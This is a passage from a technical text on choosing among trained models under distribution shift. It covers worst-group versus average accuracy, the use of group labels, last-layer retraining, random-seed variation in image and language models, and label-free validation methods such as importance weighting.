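Sagawa and colleagues assume that the test data may be any mixture of the known groups. If a model has accuracy a_g on group g, and that group makes up a share q_g of the test data, the model's overall accuracy is Σ q_g a_g. Its lowest possible overall accuracy across all mixtures is the smallest a_g, which is the worst-group accuracy. Choosing the run with the highest worst-group accuracy therefore maximises accuracy under the least favourable mixture.

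### Ties and conflicts

Suppose two models classify 4,795 new images with the same mix of groups as the Waterbirds training set.

| Group | Images | Errors, model A | Errors, model B | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 35 | 46 | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 32 | 32 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 18 | 18 | 90.2% | 90.2% |
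| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 22 | 11 | 60.7% | 80.4% |
| All | 4,795 | 107 | 107 | 97.8% | 97.8% |

Model B gets 11 more waterbirds on land right and 11 more landbirds on land wrong. The two models have the same average accuracy, but their accuracy on the smallest group differs by almost 20 points.

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM with GroupDRO, which they applied to subgroups instead of domains. With default settings, the two methods had nearly the same average accuracy on Waterbirds (97.3% and 97.4%), but worst-group accuracy was 60.0% for ERM and 76.9% for GroupDRO.

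The model with the highest average accuracy can also be the wrong one to choose. The next table compares three versions of GroupDRO, which differ in the penalty on large parameter values and in when training stopped.

| GroupDRO version | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default penalty, long training | 97.4 | 76.9 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
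| Strong penalty | 96.6 | 84.6 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| One epoch only | 93.2 | 86.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |

On both datasets, the two scores rank the versions in opposite orders. On CelebA, choosing by average accuracy would raise that average by 2.9 points but lower accuracy on blond men by 47 points. Sagawa and colleagues explain that a network trained long enough fits every training example, including the rare ones, so GroupDRO has no large group loss left to correct. A strong penalty or stopping training early prevents this.

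Average accuracy is still a useful guide among some sets of candidates. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, report eight ERM settings on Waterbirds. Across these, average and worst-group accuracy have a rank correlation of 0.76, and the setting with the lowest average, 94.4%, also has by far the lowest worst-group accuracy, 24.1%. But four settings tie at 98.0% or 98.1%, and their worst-group accuracies range from 71.5% to 76.5%. (Teney and colleagues found a clear conflict between the two scores on the same dataset.)

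### Average or worst-group selection

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, measured how much the selection score matters for seven training methods. Besides ERM and GroupDRO, they tested Just Train Twice (JTT), which briefly trains one model and then trains a second on data containing many copies of the examples the first model got wrong. The other four methods only balance the data. Two discard examples until all classes, or all groups, are the same size, and two sample rare classes or groups more often.

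The four datasets were Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. MultiNLI is a natural language inference dataset in which words such as "never" are much more common when the second sentence contradicts the first. Idrissi and colleagues drew 50 random settings for each method and dataset, ran each setting five times, and chose both the setting and the stopping epoch by worst-group validation accuracy. They then chose again by average validation accuracy. The table shows worst-group test accuracy, averaged over the four datasets.

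| Method | Group labels used in training | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by average | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5 | 57.9 | 15.6 |
| JTT | No | 74.1 | 54.4 | 19.7 |
| Reweighted classes | No | 76.2 | 63.1 | 13.1 |
| Subsampled classes | No | 69.6 | 45.2 | 24.4 |
| Reweighted groups | Yes | 78.4 | 61.2 | 17.2 |
| Subsampled groups | Yes | 78.8 | 68.4 | 10.4 |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 80.5 | 65.6 | 14.9 |

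For ERM, choosing runs by worst-group accuracy adds 15.6 points, while switching from ERM to GroupDRO, with both chosen by worst-group accuracy, adds only 7.0. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter more for model selection than for training.

The selection score also changes which method looks best. GroupDRO leads under worst-group selection, and subsampled groups lead under average selection. JTT, designed for training without group labels, leads ERM by 0.6 points when the validation data has group labels but trails it by 3.5 points when it doesn't.

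The results depend a lot on when training stops. On Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues allowed up to 360 epochs of training, but the best reweighted-groups setting stopped after about 3 and the best GroupDRO setting after about 6. For both methods, worst-group accuracy tended to peak early and then decline. It stayed much steadier with subsampled groups, which may be why that method lost the least when runs were chosen by average accuracy.

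### Worst-class accuracy as a substitute

Class labels are always available in a classification task, so a team without group labels can still choose by accuracy on the class where the model does worst. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tested this idea in a benchmark of 20 methods and 12 datasets, for which they trained more than 10,000 models. They compared three situations:

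- With group labels in both training and validation data, methods that use groups, such as GroupDRO, improved greatly, while ERM and JTT did not benefit.
- With group labels only in validation data, they chose models by worst-group accuracy.
- With no group labels at all, they chose by worst-class accuracy. Across all methods, worst-group test accuracy was on average less than 2 points lower than with labelled validation data.

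In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues used different scores to decide when to stop training. They compared each choice with an oracle that picked the stopping time with the best worst-group accuracy on the test data. The table shows the loss in points for three of their six scores and marks the datasets they classify as having imbalanced classes.

| Dataset | Imbalanced classes | Worst-class accuracy | Class-balanced accuracy | Average accuracy |
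|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Yes | 5.0 | 4.4 | 18.6 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | Yes | 0.4 | 1.3 | 30.9 |
| CivilComments | Yes | 3.2 | 3.5 | 13.7 |
| MIMICNotes, deaths predicted from clinical notes | Yes | 0.1 | 2.3 | 19.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR, chest X-rays | No | 0.9 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs | No | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Mean | | 1.8 | 2.7 | 15.0 |

Selecting runs by worst-class accuracy clearly worked better than selecting by average accuracy, but nearly all of the advantage comes from the four datasets with imbalanced classes. The gain averages 18.6 points on those four and 2.3 points on the other two.

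CelebA shows why class imbalance matters. Blond men make up 0.9% of all training images but 5.7% of the images of blond people. If a model's accuracy on blond men rises by 20 points, its average accuracy rises by 0.2 points and its accuracy on the blond class rises by 1.1 points. A model that predicts blond hair too rarely also misclassifies many blond women, which further lowers its accuracy on the blond class.

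Worst-class accuracy cannot detect a shortcut that works equally well for every class. In Colored MNIST, the colour model is more accurate than the shape model on both classes in pooled validation data, so selecting by worst-class accuracy still picks the colour model. The result in *Change is Hard* is therefore good evidence for using worst-class accuracy when the rare group belongs to a rare class, but weaker evidence for using it elsewhere.

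Even worst-group accuracy can be a poor goal on its own. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of predictions of a class that are correct. For example, a model chosen because it correctly identifies more blond men may also label more dark-haired people as blond.

### Do group labels count as oracle knowledge?

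Yu and colleagues argue that worst-group selection should count as oracle selection, at least for methods that claim not to need group information. The mixture formula supports this argument, because if every possible test distribution is a mixture of known groups, a validation set labelled by group contains labelled examples from the worst possible test distribution. The results for JTT also support it, since JTT's small lead over ERM disappeared without validation labels.

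The practice remains common. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares several methods that train without group labels, but chooses the best checkpoint of every method by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. This treats the methods equally, but does not show how well any of them would work for a team with no group labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) instead uses worst-class accuracy where group labels are unavailable.

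One reply is that a team can often label a few examples. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) presents POTER, a training method that uses a small reference set to reweight the training data. With about 60 reference examples, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.8% on Waterbirds, compared with 90.9% in its standard form. However, that experiment reduced the reference set and may not have reduced the labelled data used to choose settings.

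Labelling a photograph's background takes little effort, but someone must first realize that the background matters. A rough idea of the problem may be enough. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which produced 64 groups. GroupDRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. They tested approximate groups for training, so the result doesn't prove that such groups are also good enough for selection.

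Results on Waterbirds can understate the need for group labels, because Sagawa and colleagues deliberately balanced the backgrounds in its validation and test sets, with half of each bird type on land and half on water. Average accuracy on this validation set therefore already measures performance after the shift. POTER scored 89.3% on Waterbirds with no group labels for training or selection, choosing settings by average validation accuracy. To build a similarly balanced validation set from ordinary photographs, a team would need to know the groups.

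Whether choosing runs with group-labelled validation data counts as oracle selection therefore depends on what is claimed about the method. A team that knows its rare groups and can label some examples has good reason to use those labels, but a researcher who presents a method as needing no group labels should also choose its settings without them.

### What a small group can reveal

Sagawa and colleagues balanced the Waterbirds validation set because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure accuracy reliably. If its 1,199 images had the same mix as the training set, only 14 would show waterbirds on land, and one more error would lower that group's accuracy by 7 points. At 72% accuracy, the standard error would be 12 points. The balanced set has about 130 such images, so the standard error is about 4 points.

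Worst-group accuracy has a standard deviation of about 3 points across seven of the eight ERM settings that Kirichenko and colleagues report, excluding the one that failed badly. If 20 runs varied by that much, the earlier formula gives an average gain of 1.4 points from choosing by accuracy on 14 images, 3.4 from accuracy on 130 images, and 5.6 from choosing by a perfect score.

Fourteen images would usually be enough to distinguish the GroupDRO versions on CelebA, which have worst-group accuracies of 41.1% and 88.3%. They would be of little use for choosing between runs with accuracies of 85% and 88%.

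Taking the minimum over groups also biases the estimate downward. When a model is equally accurate on two small groups, one of the two measured accuracies will usually be too low by chance, and the lower one is reported as the worst-group accuracy. With independent standard errors of 12 points, this measured worst-group accuracy is on average about 7 points below the true value. Choosing the best of many runs biases the chosen run's score upward, so the final figure may be too high or too low.

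*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used a method that corrects an unwanted feature at one layer of a network, and chose the layer by the average of the group accuracies on validation data. On a version of CelebA with very few minority examples, layer 1 had the best validation score, but layer 6 did best on the test data. The study attributes the poor choice to having so few minority examples that each one had a large influence on the score.

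### Choosing with the labels or training on them

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has group labels should use them to improve the model, not only to tune settings. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), starts with a network trained by ordinary ERM and replaces its last layer with one trained on a small set containing equal numbers of examples from every group. The rest of the network stays fixed.

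This can work because the network has often learned the right features but gives too much weight to the wrong ones. An ERM model trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same model reached 93.7%, so it had learned to recognize the birds.

For the balanced set, they kept all validation examples from the smallest group and an equal number from each other group. They repeated this with ten random subsets and averaged the resulting weights. They tuned only one setting, a penalty that removes unhelpful features. They chose it by training on half of the validation set and scoring on the other half, then retrained on the whole set.

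The table compares worst-group accuracies. The middle column comes from Idrissi and colleagues and the others from Kirichenko and colleagues.

| Dataset | ERM without group labels | ERM, labels used for choosing | DFR, labels used for retraining and tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 85.5 | 92.9 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 79.7 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 67.6 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 61.3 | 70.1 |
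| Average | 60.8 | 73.5 | 81.5 |

Retraining beats selection by 7 to 9 points on every dataset. The two studies trained their networks differently, which may explain some of the gap. A comparison within Kirichenko and colleagues' own experiments avoids that problem. The best of their eight ERM settings on Waterbirds has a worst-group accuracy of 76.5%, so even perfect selection among them could do no better than that. After they retrained the last layer, the worst of the eight reached 88.0%.

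Retraining also makes the original choice less important. Across the eight settings, the range of worst-group accuracy shrinks from 52 points to 5.

The labelled examples help partly because the network has not seen them. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried a version that retrained the last layer on group-balanced training data and used the validation labels only for tuning. This version had more group labels in total but averaged 75.1% instead of 81.5%. When they removed the minority groups from the first stage of training and saved them for the last layer, the average rose to 79.6%. A team can therefore get much of the benefit by holding back rare examples from its training set, if it can identify them.

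The small balanced set is not enough to train a whole network. In one experiment on Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues obtained 93.1% by retraining only the last layer, but 35.6% by retraining all layers from scratch.

Yang and colleagues found that the benefit of balancing the data used to train the last layer depends on the dataset. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets dominated by a misleading correlation, and by 11.9 points where the main problem was imbalanced classes. It did not help where some attributes were rare, and it lowered accuracy by 0.4 points where the test data contained attributes absent from training. In such cases, the network may not have learned the features that a new last layer would need.

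Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that DFR can improve accuracy on the worst group in medical data but remains susceptible to misleading correlations. When the correlation is known and the network has good features, the evidence favours using most group labels to retrain the last layer. A team should still keep some labelled examples out of both retraining and tuning, because it needs them to tell whether retraining fails on its own data.

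## ImageNet and language models that differ only in random seed

To choose between random seeds, a team has to measure the finished models. It can learn which learning rate tends to suit its data and reuse it, but there is no reason to expect a seed that gave a good model on one task to give a good one on the next. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) checked the popular belief that seed 42 works better than others and found that none of five seeds was consistently best across a range of language tasks.

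### The protocol

D'Amour and colleagues used the same procedure in all their experiments. They retrain a model many times and change only something that should not matter, usually the seed. They confirm that the runs tie on the standard test, and then they give every run the same stress tests. They ask three things about the results:

- **Size.** Do the runs spread out more on the stress test than on the standard test?
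- **Predictability.** Do runs with higher standard scores also do better on the stress test?
- **Systematic differences.** Are some runs really better than others, or did the errors just fall unevenly by chance?

In the formula for the gain from selection, the size of the spread gives s_T if the differences are systematic, and the predictability gives r for a team that selects by the standard score.

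The protocol can show that a training procedure is underspecified, but it can't rule this out. Fifty seeds sample only a few of the models that fit the training data, and a procedure that returns the same bad model every time would show no spread across seeds.

### Fifty image classifiers

For the image experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times with different seeds. They also took BiT-L, a larger model pretrained on 300 million images, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times.

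They used two kinds of stress test. ImageNet-C applies artificial corruptions to ImageNet's test images, and they used strong versions of four corruptions. ObjectNet consists of new photographs of household objects, often at odd angles or in unexpected places. The table gives the mean accuracy across runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
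|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, a summary for a general audience, D'Amour and Heller (2021) say that accuracy on some corruptions varied by "orders of magnitude more" than on the standard test. This is true of the variance, which is more than 400 times larger on pixelated images. The standard deviation is a little over 20 times larger on those images, and only about three times larger on images with changed brightness.

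Nearly all of the 2.4-point spread on pixelated images reflects real differences between the runs. With 50,000 test images and an accuracy near 20%, sampling error is below 0.2 points.

ImageNet accuracy did not predict these differences. For every corruption, the 95% interval for the rank correlation with ImageNet accuracy included zero, which with 50 runs means the estimated correlation was less than about 0.28. Fifty runs are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the results show none that a team could rely on.

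Pretraining BiT on far more data made it much more accurate than ResNet-50 on corrupted images, but its accuracy still varied between seeds. When the contrast changed, accuracy varied more across BiT's runs than across ResNet-50's. One reason may be that ResNet-50 got only 9% of those images right, which left little room for its runs to differ.

### The gain from picking the best of fifty

The highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 2.4 points, always picking the run with the highest accuracy on pixelated images would therefore gain an average of 2.25 × 2.4 = 5.4 points over picking a run at random, raising accuracy from 19.7% to about 25%.

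Picking the run with the best ImageNet accuracy would gain very little of this. Jordan's estimate of the true spread between runs, about 0.03 points, also applies to ordinary ImageNet training. If it holds for these 50 runs, whose measured scores had a standard deviation of about 0.11 points, the correlation r between ImageNet score and accuracy on pixelated images cannot exceed about 0.27, and the gain cannot exceed 1.5 points. If r were 0.1, the gain would be half a point.

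A small validation set of pixelated images would do much better. With 400 images, the sampling error is 2 points, r is 0.77 and the expected gain is 4.2 points. The team would not need new labels, because it could pixelate images it had already labelled.

Some teams combine the predictions of all their runs in an ensemble instead of choosing one run. D'Amour and colleagues tried this with the 50 ResNet-50 models. On pixelated images, the best single run was more accurate than the ensemble.

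Still, training 50 models takes a lot of compute for a gain of 5 points. The average BiT run was 36 points better than the average ResNet-50 run on the same images, and a team that expects pixelated images could include some in its training data. Choosing among seeds makes most sense when the runs already exist or the team has no other improvements left to make.

### Smaller differences on ObjectNet

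The corruptions are artificial, and a team will rarely receive images as badly pixelated as these. ObjectNet's photographs are closer to what a team might receive in practice, and the seed mattered much less on them than on the corrupted images. The standard deviation across runs was about twice as large as on ImageNet for ResNet-50, and five times as large for BiT.

D'Amour and colleagues tested whether differences this small could be due to chance by comparing the spread in accuracy with the spread expected if errors were distributed among the runs at random. On ObjectNet, the spread was larger than chance would be likely to produce (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50 and below 0.001 for BiT). On ImageNet, it was about what chance would produce (p = 0.203 and 0.474), in line with Jordan's estimate. Some runs were therefore better than others on ObjectNet, but not detectably so on ImageNet.

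ImageNet accuracy was also a better guide here. Its rank correlation with ObjectNet accuracy was 0.22 for ResNet-50, with an interval that included zero, and 0.47 for BiT, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.71. A perfect choice among the 30 BiT runs would gain about 1 point on ObjectNet, and choosing by ImageNet accuracy would gain about half that. This result is far less dramatic than the one for pixelated images, and a team with a similar shift could reasonably decide that the choice of seed isn't worth much effort.

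### One hundred BERT runs

The best-known language result is from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, in which McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's 2018 language model BERT 100 times on MultiNLI. All the runs started from the same pretrained parameters and differed only in the initial parameters of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

On held-out MultiNLI examples, accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. Pairs of runs gave the same answer to 93.1% of the examples on average, so chance could explain most of that range.

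McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which checks whether a model uses sentence structure or relies on a shortcut, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another whenever it uses the same words. For example, "The doctor paid the actor" does not follow from "The doctor was paid by the actor", although the second sentence contains every word of the first. HANS includes cases where the shortcuts give the right answer and cases where they don't.

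Every run scored at least 93% when this word-overlap shortcut gave the right answer, but accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% when it gave the wrong one. The table breaks these wrong-answer cases down by the construction the model has to understand.

| Construction | Worst run | Mean | Best run | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% | 18 |
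| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% | 14 |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% | 15 |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% | 1 |

The most striking result is in the first row. The seed largely determined whether a model recognized that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". No run lost more than a few points on the examples where the shortcut was right, so the better runs weren't simply more inclined to answer "does not follow".

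The selection formula fits these results fairly well. For swapped subjects and objects, it predicts that the best of 100 runs would score about 62%, and the actual best scored 66%. Guessing would score 50%, so even the best run had learned the distinction poorly. No choice of seed would help with passives, which every run got wrong almost every time. D'Amour and colleagues would describe the failure on swapped subjects and objects as underspecification, because some runs largely avoid it. The failure on passives looks like a defect of the training procedure as a whole.

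Other researchers had already seen this kind of variation in artificial tasks. McCoy and colleagues cite a study by Weber and others in which 50 runs all scored above 99% in distribution, but their accuracy on one shifted test ranged from nearly 0% to over 90%. Researchers had designed the training data for such tasks to leave out certain kinds of example, whereas MultiNLI is an ordinary dataset, not designed to be ambiguous.

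McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different solutions fit the data equally well, and that the seed decides which one training reaches. Later work on the same 100 models supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and others found that the models with better syntax and the models that relied on word overlap occupy separate basins, regions of parameter space where the loss is low. The loss rises partway along a straight line from a model in one basin to a model in the other. The two groups therefore seem to have learned different solutions, which would be unlikely if their HANS scores differed only by chance.

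### What the standard score predicts for BERT

McCoy and colleagues suspected that models would vary even more if pretraining was repeated too. D'Amour and colleagues therefore extended the experiment to five copies of BERT pretrained with different seeds, fine-tuning each one 20 times. The 100 models again scored within about one point of each other on MultiNLI, but on many of the stress tests, scores depended systematically on both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed. Most teams download a single pretrained model, so they never see the variation due to the pretraining seed.

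Besides HANS, the evaluation included stress tests that alter MultiNLI examples, for instance by adding spelling errors or meaningless phrases. The rank correlation between MultiNLI and HANS scores was 0.07. The correlations between MultiNLI scores and scores on the two versions of the spelling test were 0.40 and 0.43, the highest of any stress test.

Spelling errors probably gave a higher correlation because a misspelled MultiNLI example is still mostly a MultiNLI example. A run that is slightly better at the original task keeps some of that advantage. HANS, by contrast, consists of sentences written to make a heuristic that works on MultiNLI fail.

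By the selection formula, choosing the run with the best MultiNLI score would give about 43% of the possible gain on the spelling test, but only 7% on HANS. The HANS figure is uncertain. With 100 independent runs, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.07 would be about −0.13 to 0.26, and the uncertainty here is probably larger because these runs shared only five pretrainings. Even if the correlation were 0.26, choosing by MultiNLI score would miss about three quarters of the possible gain on HANS.

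The same paper reports similar variation in how much BERT models rely on correlations between gender and occupation, and in medical models.

### Choosing on one shift for another

If the standard score doesn't help a team choose a run, the stress tests give little reason to expect that the run that does best on HANS will be more robust in general. D'Amour and colleagues found mostly weak correlations among the stress tests, except between versions of the same test. Each alteration of MultiNLI comes in two versions, one made from the kinds of text used in training and one from other kinds. A run that handles spelling errors well in one version tends to handle them well in the other, but its score on spelling errors is a poor guide to how it handles swapped subjects and objects.

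D'Amour and Heller make the same point about images. They follow one of the 50 ResNet-50 models across four corruptions to show that a model that performs well on one corruption does not necessarily perform well on another.

Suppose that accuracies on two stress tests have a correlation of 0.1 across runs. Choosing the best of 50 runs by the first test then gains 2.25 standard deviations on that test but only about 0.2 on the second. A team that cares about several requirements can instead choose the run with the highest average standardized score. With k uncorrelated tests, this average has a correlation of 1/√k with each test. With four such tests, the chosen run would be about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean on each, half the gain from choosing by that test alone.

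A set of runs is also unlikely to include one that does well on every test. If four tests are uncorrelated, a run has a 1 in 256 chance of being in the top quarter on all four, so a set of 50 runs will usually contain no such run.

The weak correlations between stress tests also make separate shifted validation data less useful for choosing a run. The exception is when the validation data and the target are closely related, as with the randomly assigned wildlife cameras.

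### Larger language models

These experiments used older models. BERT has at most a few hundred million parameters, and teams now usually adapt models many times larger. Few researchers have fine-tuned these larger models with even a handful of seeds, because it is expensive, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out. That study uses three seeds.

The closest recent work is *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* by Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned language models from the OPT and OLMo2 families, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, on up to 128 examples from either MultiNLI or SNLI, a similar dataset. They tested each model on seven other datasets, including HANS, and repeated every experiment three times.

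Some of the largest models that Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned show the pattern that McCoy and colleagues found, in which runs score almost the same in distribution but differ widely on shifted data. OLMo2 32B, fine-tuned on SNLI, scored 98.0 ± 0.1% in distribution over three runs, but 84.1 ± 5.1% on MultiNLI and 60.7 ± 5.8% on SciTail, a set of science questions. OPT 30B had the same small spread in distribution, but ±5.6 points on HANS. Other models also varied in distribution. When OLMo2 32B was fine-tuned on MultiNLI instead, its in-distribution accuracy varied by ±12 points, so in-distribution validation could have identified the bad runs. With three runs and so few training examples, these figures don't show how much seeds matter when a team fine-tunes on a full dataset.

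Their main question was whether a model that does well on one shifted dataset also does well on another. Better models tend to do better everywhere, so they first removed the effect of in-distribution accuracy. For each checkpoint t and shifted dataset d, they calculated

e_t^d = s_t^d − f^d(s_t),

where s_t^d is accuracy on the shifted dataset, s_t is in-distribution accuracy, and f^d is a fitted curve that predicts one from the other. The correlation of these differences between two shifted datasets shows whether checkpoints that are better than expected on one are also better than expected on the other.

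Boglioni and colleagues found no general pattern, because the same two datasets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another. The correlations also did not get stronger in larger models. This agrees with the BERT results, although those came from 100 finished runs and these came from checkpoints within training runs. Some of the inconsistency may be noise, since the OPT models scored close to 50% on several of the datasets. That is no better than guessing, and it is hard to tell from such scores which checkpoint is better.

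*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a newer and larger model, with 35 billion parameters, using three seeds and the same data, settings and number of training steps. Changing the seed affected the scores more than any change to the data or training recipe it tested, and the variance from training was roughly twice the sampling variance that researchers usually report. A researcher with one run per recipe could therefore easily pick the wrong recipe. Some behaviours hardly changed between seeds. The study used a fixed benchmark rather than a set of stress tests, so its results do not show that tied runs differ after a shift.

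Fine-tuning can also be unstable enough that runs differ in their in-distribution performance. Jordan found that the test accuracy of BERT-Large could vary by more than 15 points between seeds, and that much of this variation reflected real differences between the runs. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* reports a standard deviation of about 4 points (a variance of 18.2) on one language task with RoBERTa-large, a model related to BERT. In such cases, a team can use ordinary validation data to discard the failed runs.

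Sometimes no choice of run would help. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) trained LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B on artificial reasoning tasks with a fixed number of steps. Both models scored perfectly on new problems of the same length and failed almost completely on problems of other lengths, with little variation. A team with results like these needs different training data or a different method.

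## Choosing without labels from the shifted data

A team that expects pixelated photographs can pixelate its existing photographs and keep their labels. Most teams cannot produce labelled shifted data so easily. A hospital about to adopt a model may have thousands of scans without diagnoses, and a developer who sells to many hospitals may not even have the scans. Researchers have proposed several ways to choose among training runs without labelled shifted data. Some use unlabelled inputs from the target, while others use only the training domains or the trained network itself.

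### Reweighting the old validation data

Importance-weighted validation keeps the labelled examples from the source, which is the distribution of the training data, but gives more weight to those that resemble the target. Let p_S(x) and p_T(x) be the densities of input x in the source and the target, and let ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss of model f on an example with label y. Then

E_T[ℓ(f(x), y)] = E_S[ (p_T(x)/p_S(x)) × ℓ(f(x), y) ].

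The team averages the weighted losses over its validation set for each candidate and keeps the candidate with the lowest average. It can get the weights without estimating either density by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If g(x) is the classifier's probability that x came from the target, and ρ is the share of the pooled inputs that came from the target, the weight is g(x)/(1 − g(x)) × (1 − ρ)/ρ.

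The formula needs two conditions. A given input must have the same label probabilities in the source and the target, so that only the mix of inputs changes (covariate shift). Every kind of input found in the target must also occur in the source.

Colored MNIST breaks the first condition. If each image is reduced to one bit of shape and one of colour, the two bits point to different labels on 32.5% of the pooled training images and 70% of the reversed domain's images. The correct weights are therefore 2.15 for conflicting images and 0.44 for the others. On the conflicting training images, colour gives the right label 65% of the time. After weighting, the colour model's estimated accuracy is 74% and the shape model's is 53%. A team using these correct weights would pick the colour model, although its true accuracy in the reversed domain is 10% and the shape model's is 75%.

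When the second condition nearly fails, a few examples get most of the weight. With n validation examples and weights w, the effective sample size is roughly n / E_S[w²]. If one feature is normally distributed and its mean shifts by δ standard deviations, E_S[w²] = exp(δ²). The effective size of a 10,000-example sample then falls to about 3,700 after a shift of one standard deviation, 183 after two and about one after three. Small shifts in many features add up, so half a standard deviation in each of 20 independent features reduces it to 67. A classifier could probably separate photographs from sketches almost perfectly, which would leave few useful examples to reweight.

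*Nonlinear Embedding Transform for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) describes a cruder version. It weights the source examples to bring their average features close to the target's, then uses the 30% with the largest weights as an ordinary validation set. This limits the influence of any single example, but the selected examples may still be unlike the target.

*Moment-Based Domain Adaptation* (2020) uses another method, reverse validation. A candidate labels the target inputs, a second model is trained on those labels, and the second model is scored on labelled source data. If the candidate's labels were nonsense, the second model should do badly. On Colored MNIST, however, a colour model would label the reversed domain by colour, and the second model would learn colour from those labels. It would then score 85% on the source, compared with 75% for a model that uses shape.

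### An estimator tested on intensive-care records

Hospital data add a further problem, because doctors learn some outcomes only for the patients they test. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for this and for covariate shift together. Let D be 1 if the outcome is known and 0 otherwise, and let π(x) be the probability that a source patient with features x has a known outcome. The expected loss L in the target is then

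E_T[L] = E_S[ (p_T(x)/p_S(x)) × (D/π(x)) × L ].

Ulichney and Coston fit a model that predicts the loss from a patient's features, average its predictions over the unlabelled target patients, and add a weighted correction for its errors on labelled source patients. The remaining bias depends on products of the loss model's errors and the errors in the weights, so it can be small even if both are somewhat inaccurate.

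They tested the estimator on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to American intensive-care units. They trained one prediction model on a typical hospital and estimated its error in three hospitals with different patients. The patient features were real, but the outcomes were simulated, so the true error was known. The estimator had the least bias in all three hospitals. Its total error was among the lowest, though a method that corrected only for covariate shift did about as well in one hospital, and a method that corrected only for missing outcomes did about as well in another. In the third, the intervals were too wide to tell the methods apart.

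Nobody knows the true error for real laboratory outcomes, such as raised levels of a heart-failure marker, so Ulichney and Coston could only compare estimates. For that marker, the unadjusted error from the original hospital was well below their estimate in two of the three hospitals.

They also violated the assumptions one at a time in synthetic data. Reducing the overlap between source and target did only limited harm, and their estimator remained the least biased. But every estimator became increasingly biased as the relation between features and outcome changed. Colored MNIST has the same problem, and better statistical methods cannot fix it because the unlabelled target data contain no information about the new relation.

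Ulichney and Coston estimate the error of a single model and do not test whether the estimates rank several candidates correctly. Since the formula is linear in the loss, a team could apply it to the difference between two runs' losses. Errors common to both runs would then cancel, but the interval around the difference would have to be very narrow to separate tied runs.

### Making the validation data as different as possible

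A team without any target inputs can still choose how to split its own labelled data. *Clustering-Based Validation Splits for Model Selection under Domain Shift* (Napoli and White, 2024) proposes making the training and validation parts as different as possible, so that each candidate is tested under roughly the largest shift the available data allow.

They measure the difference by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between the average features of the two parts after a kernel function has mapped them into another space. Searching every possible split would be hopeless, but the problem has a convenient form. For parts of size n_T and n_V, with n examples in total,

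MMD² = n/(n_T n_V) × (Q − Q_T − Q_V),

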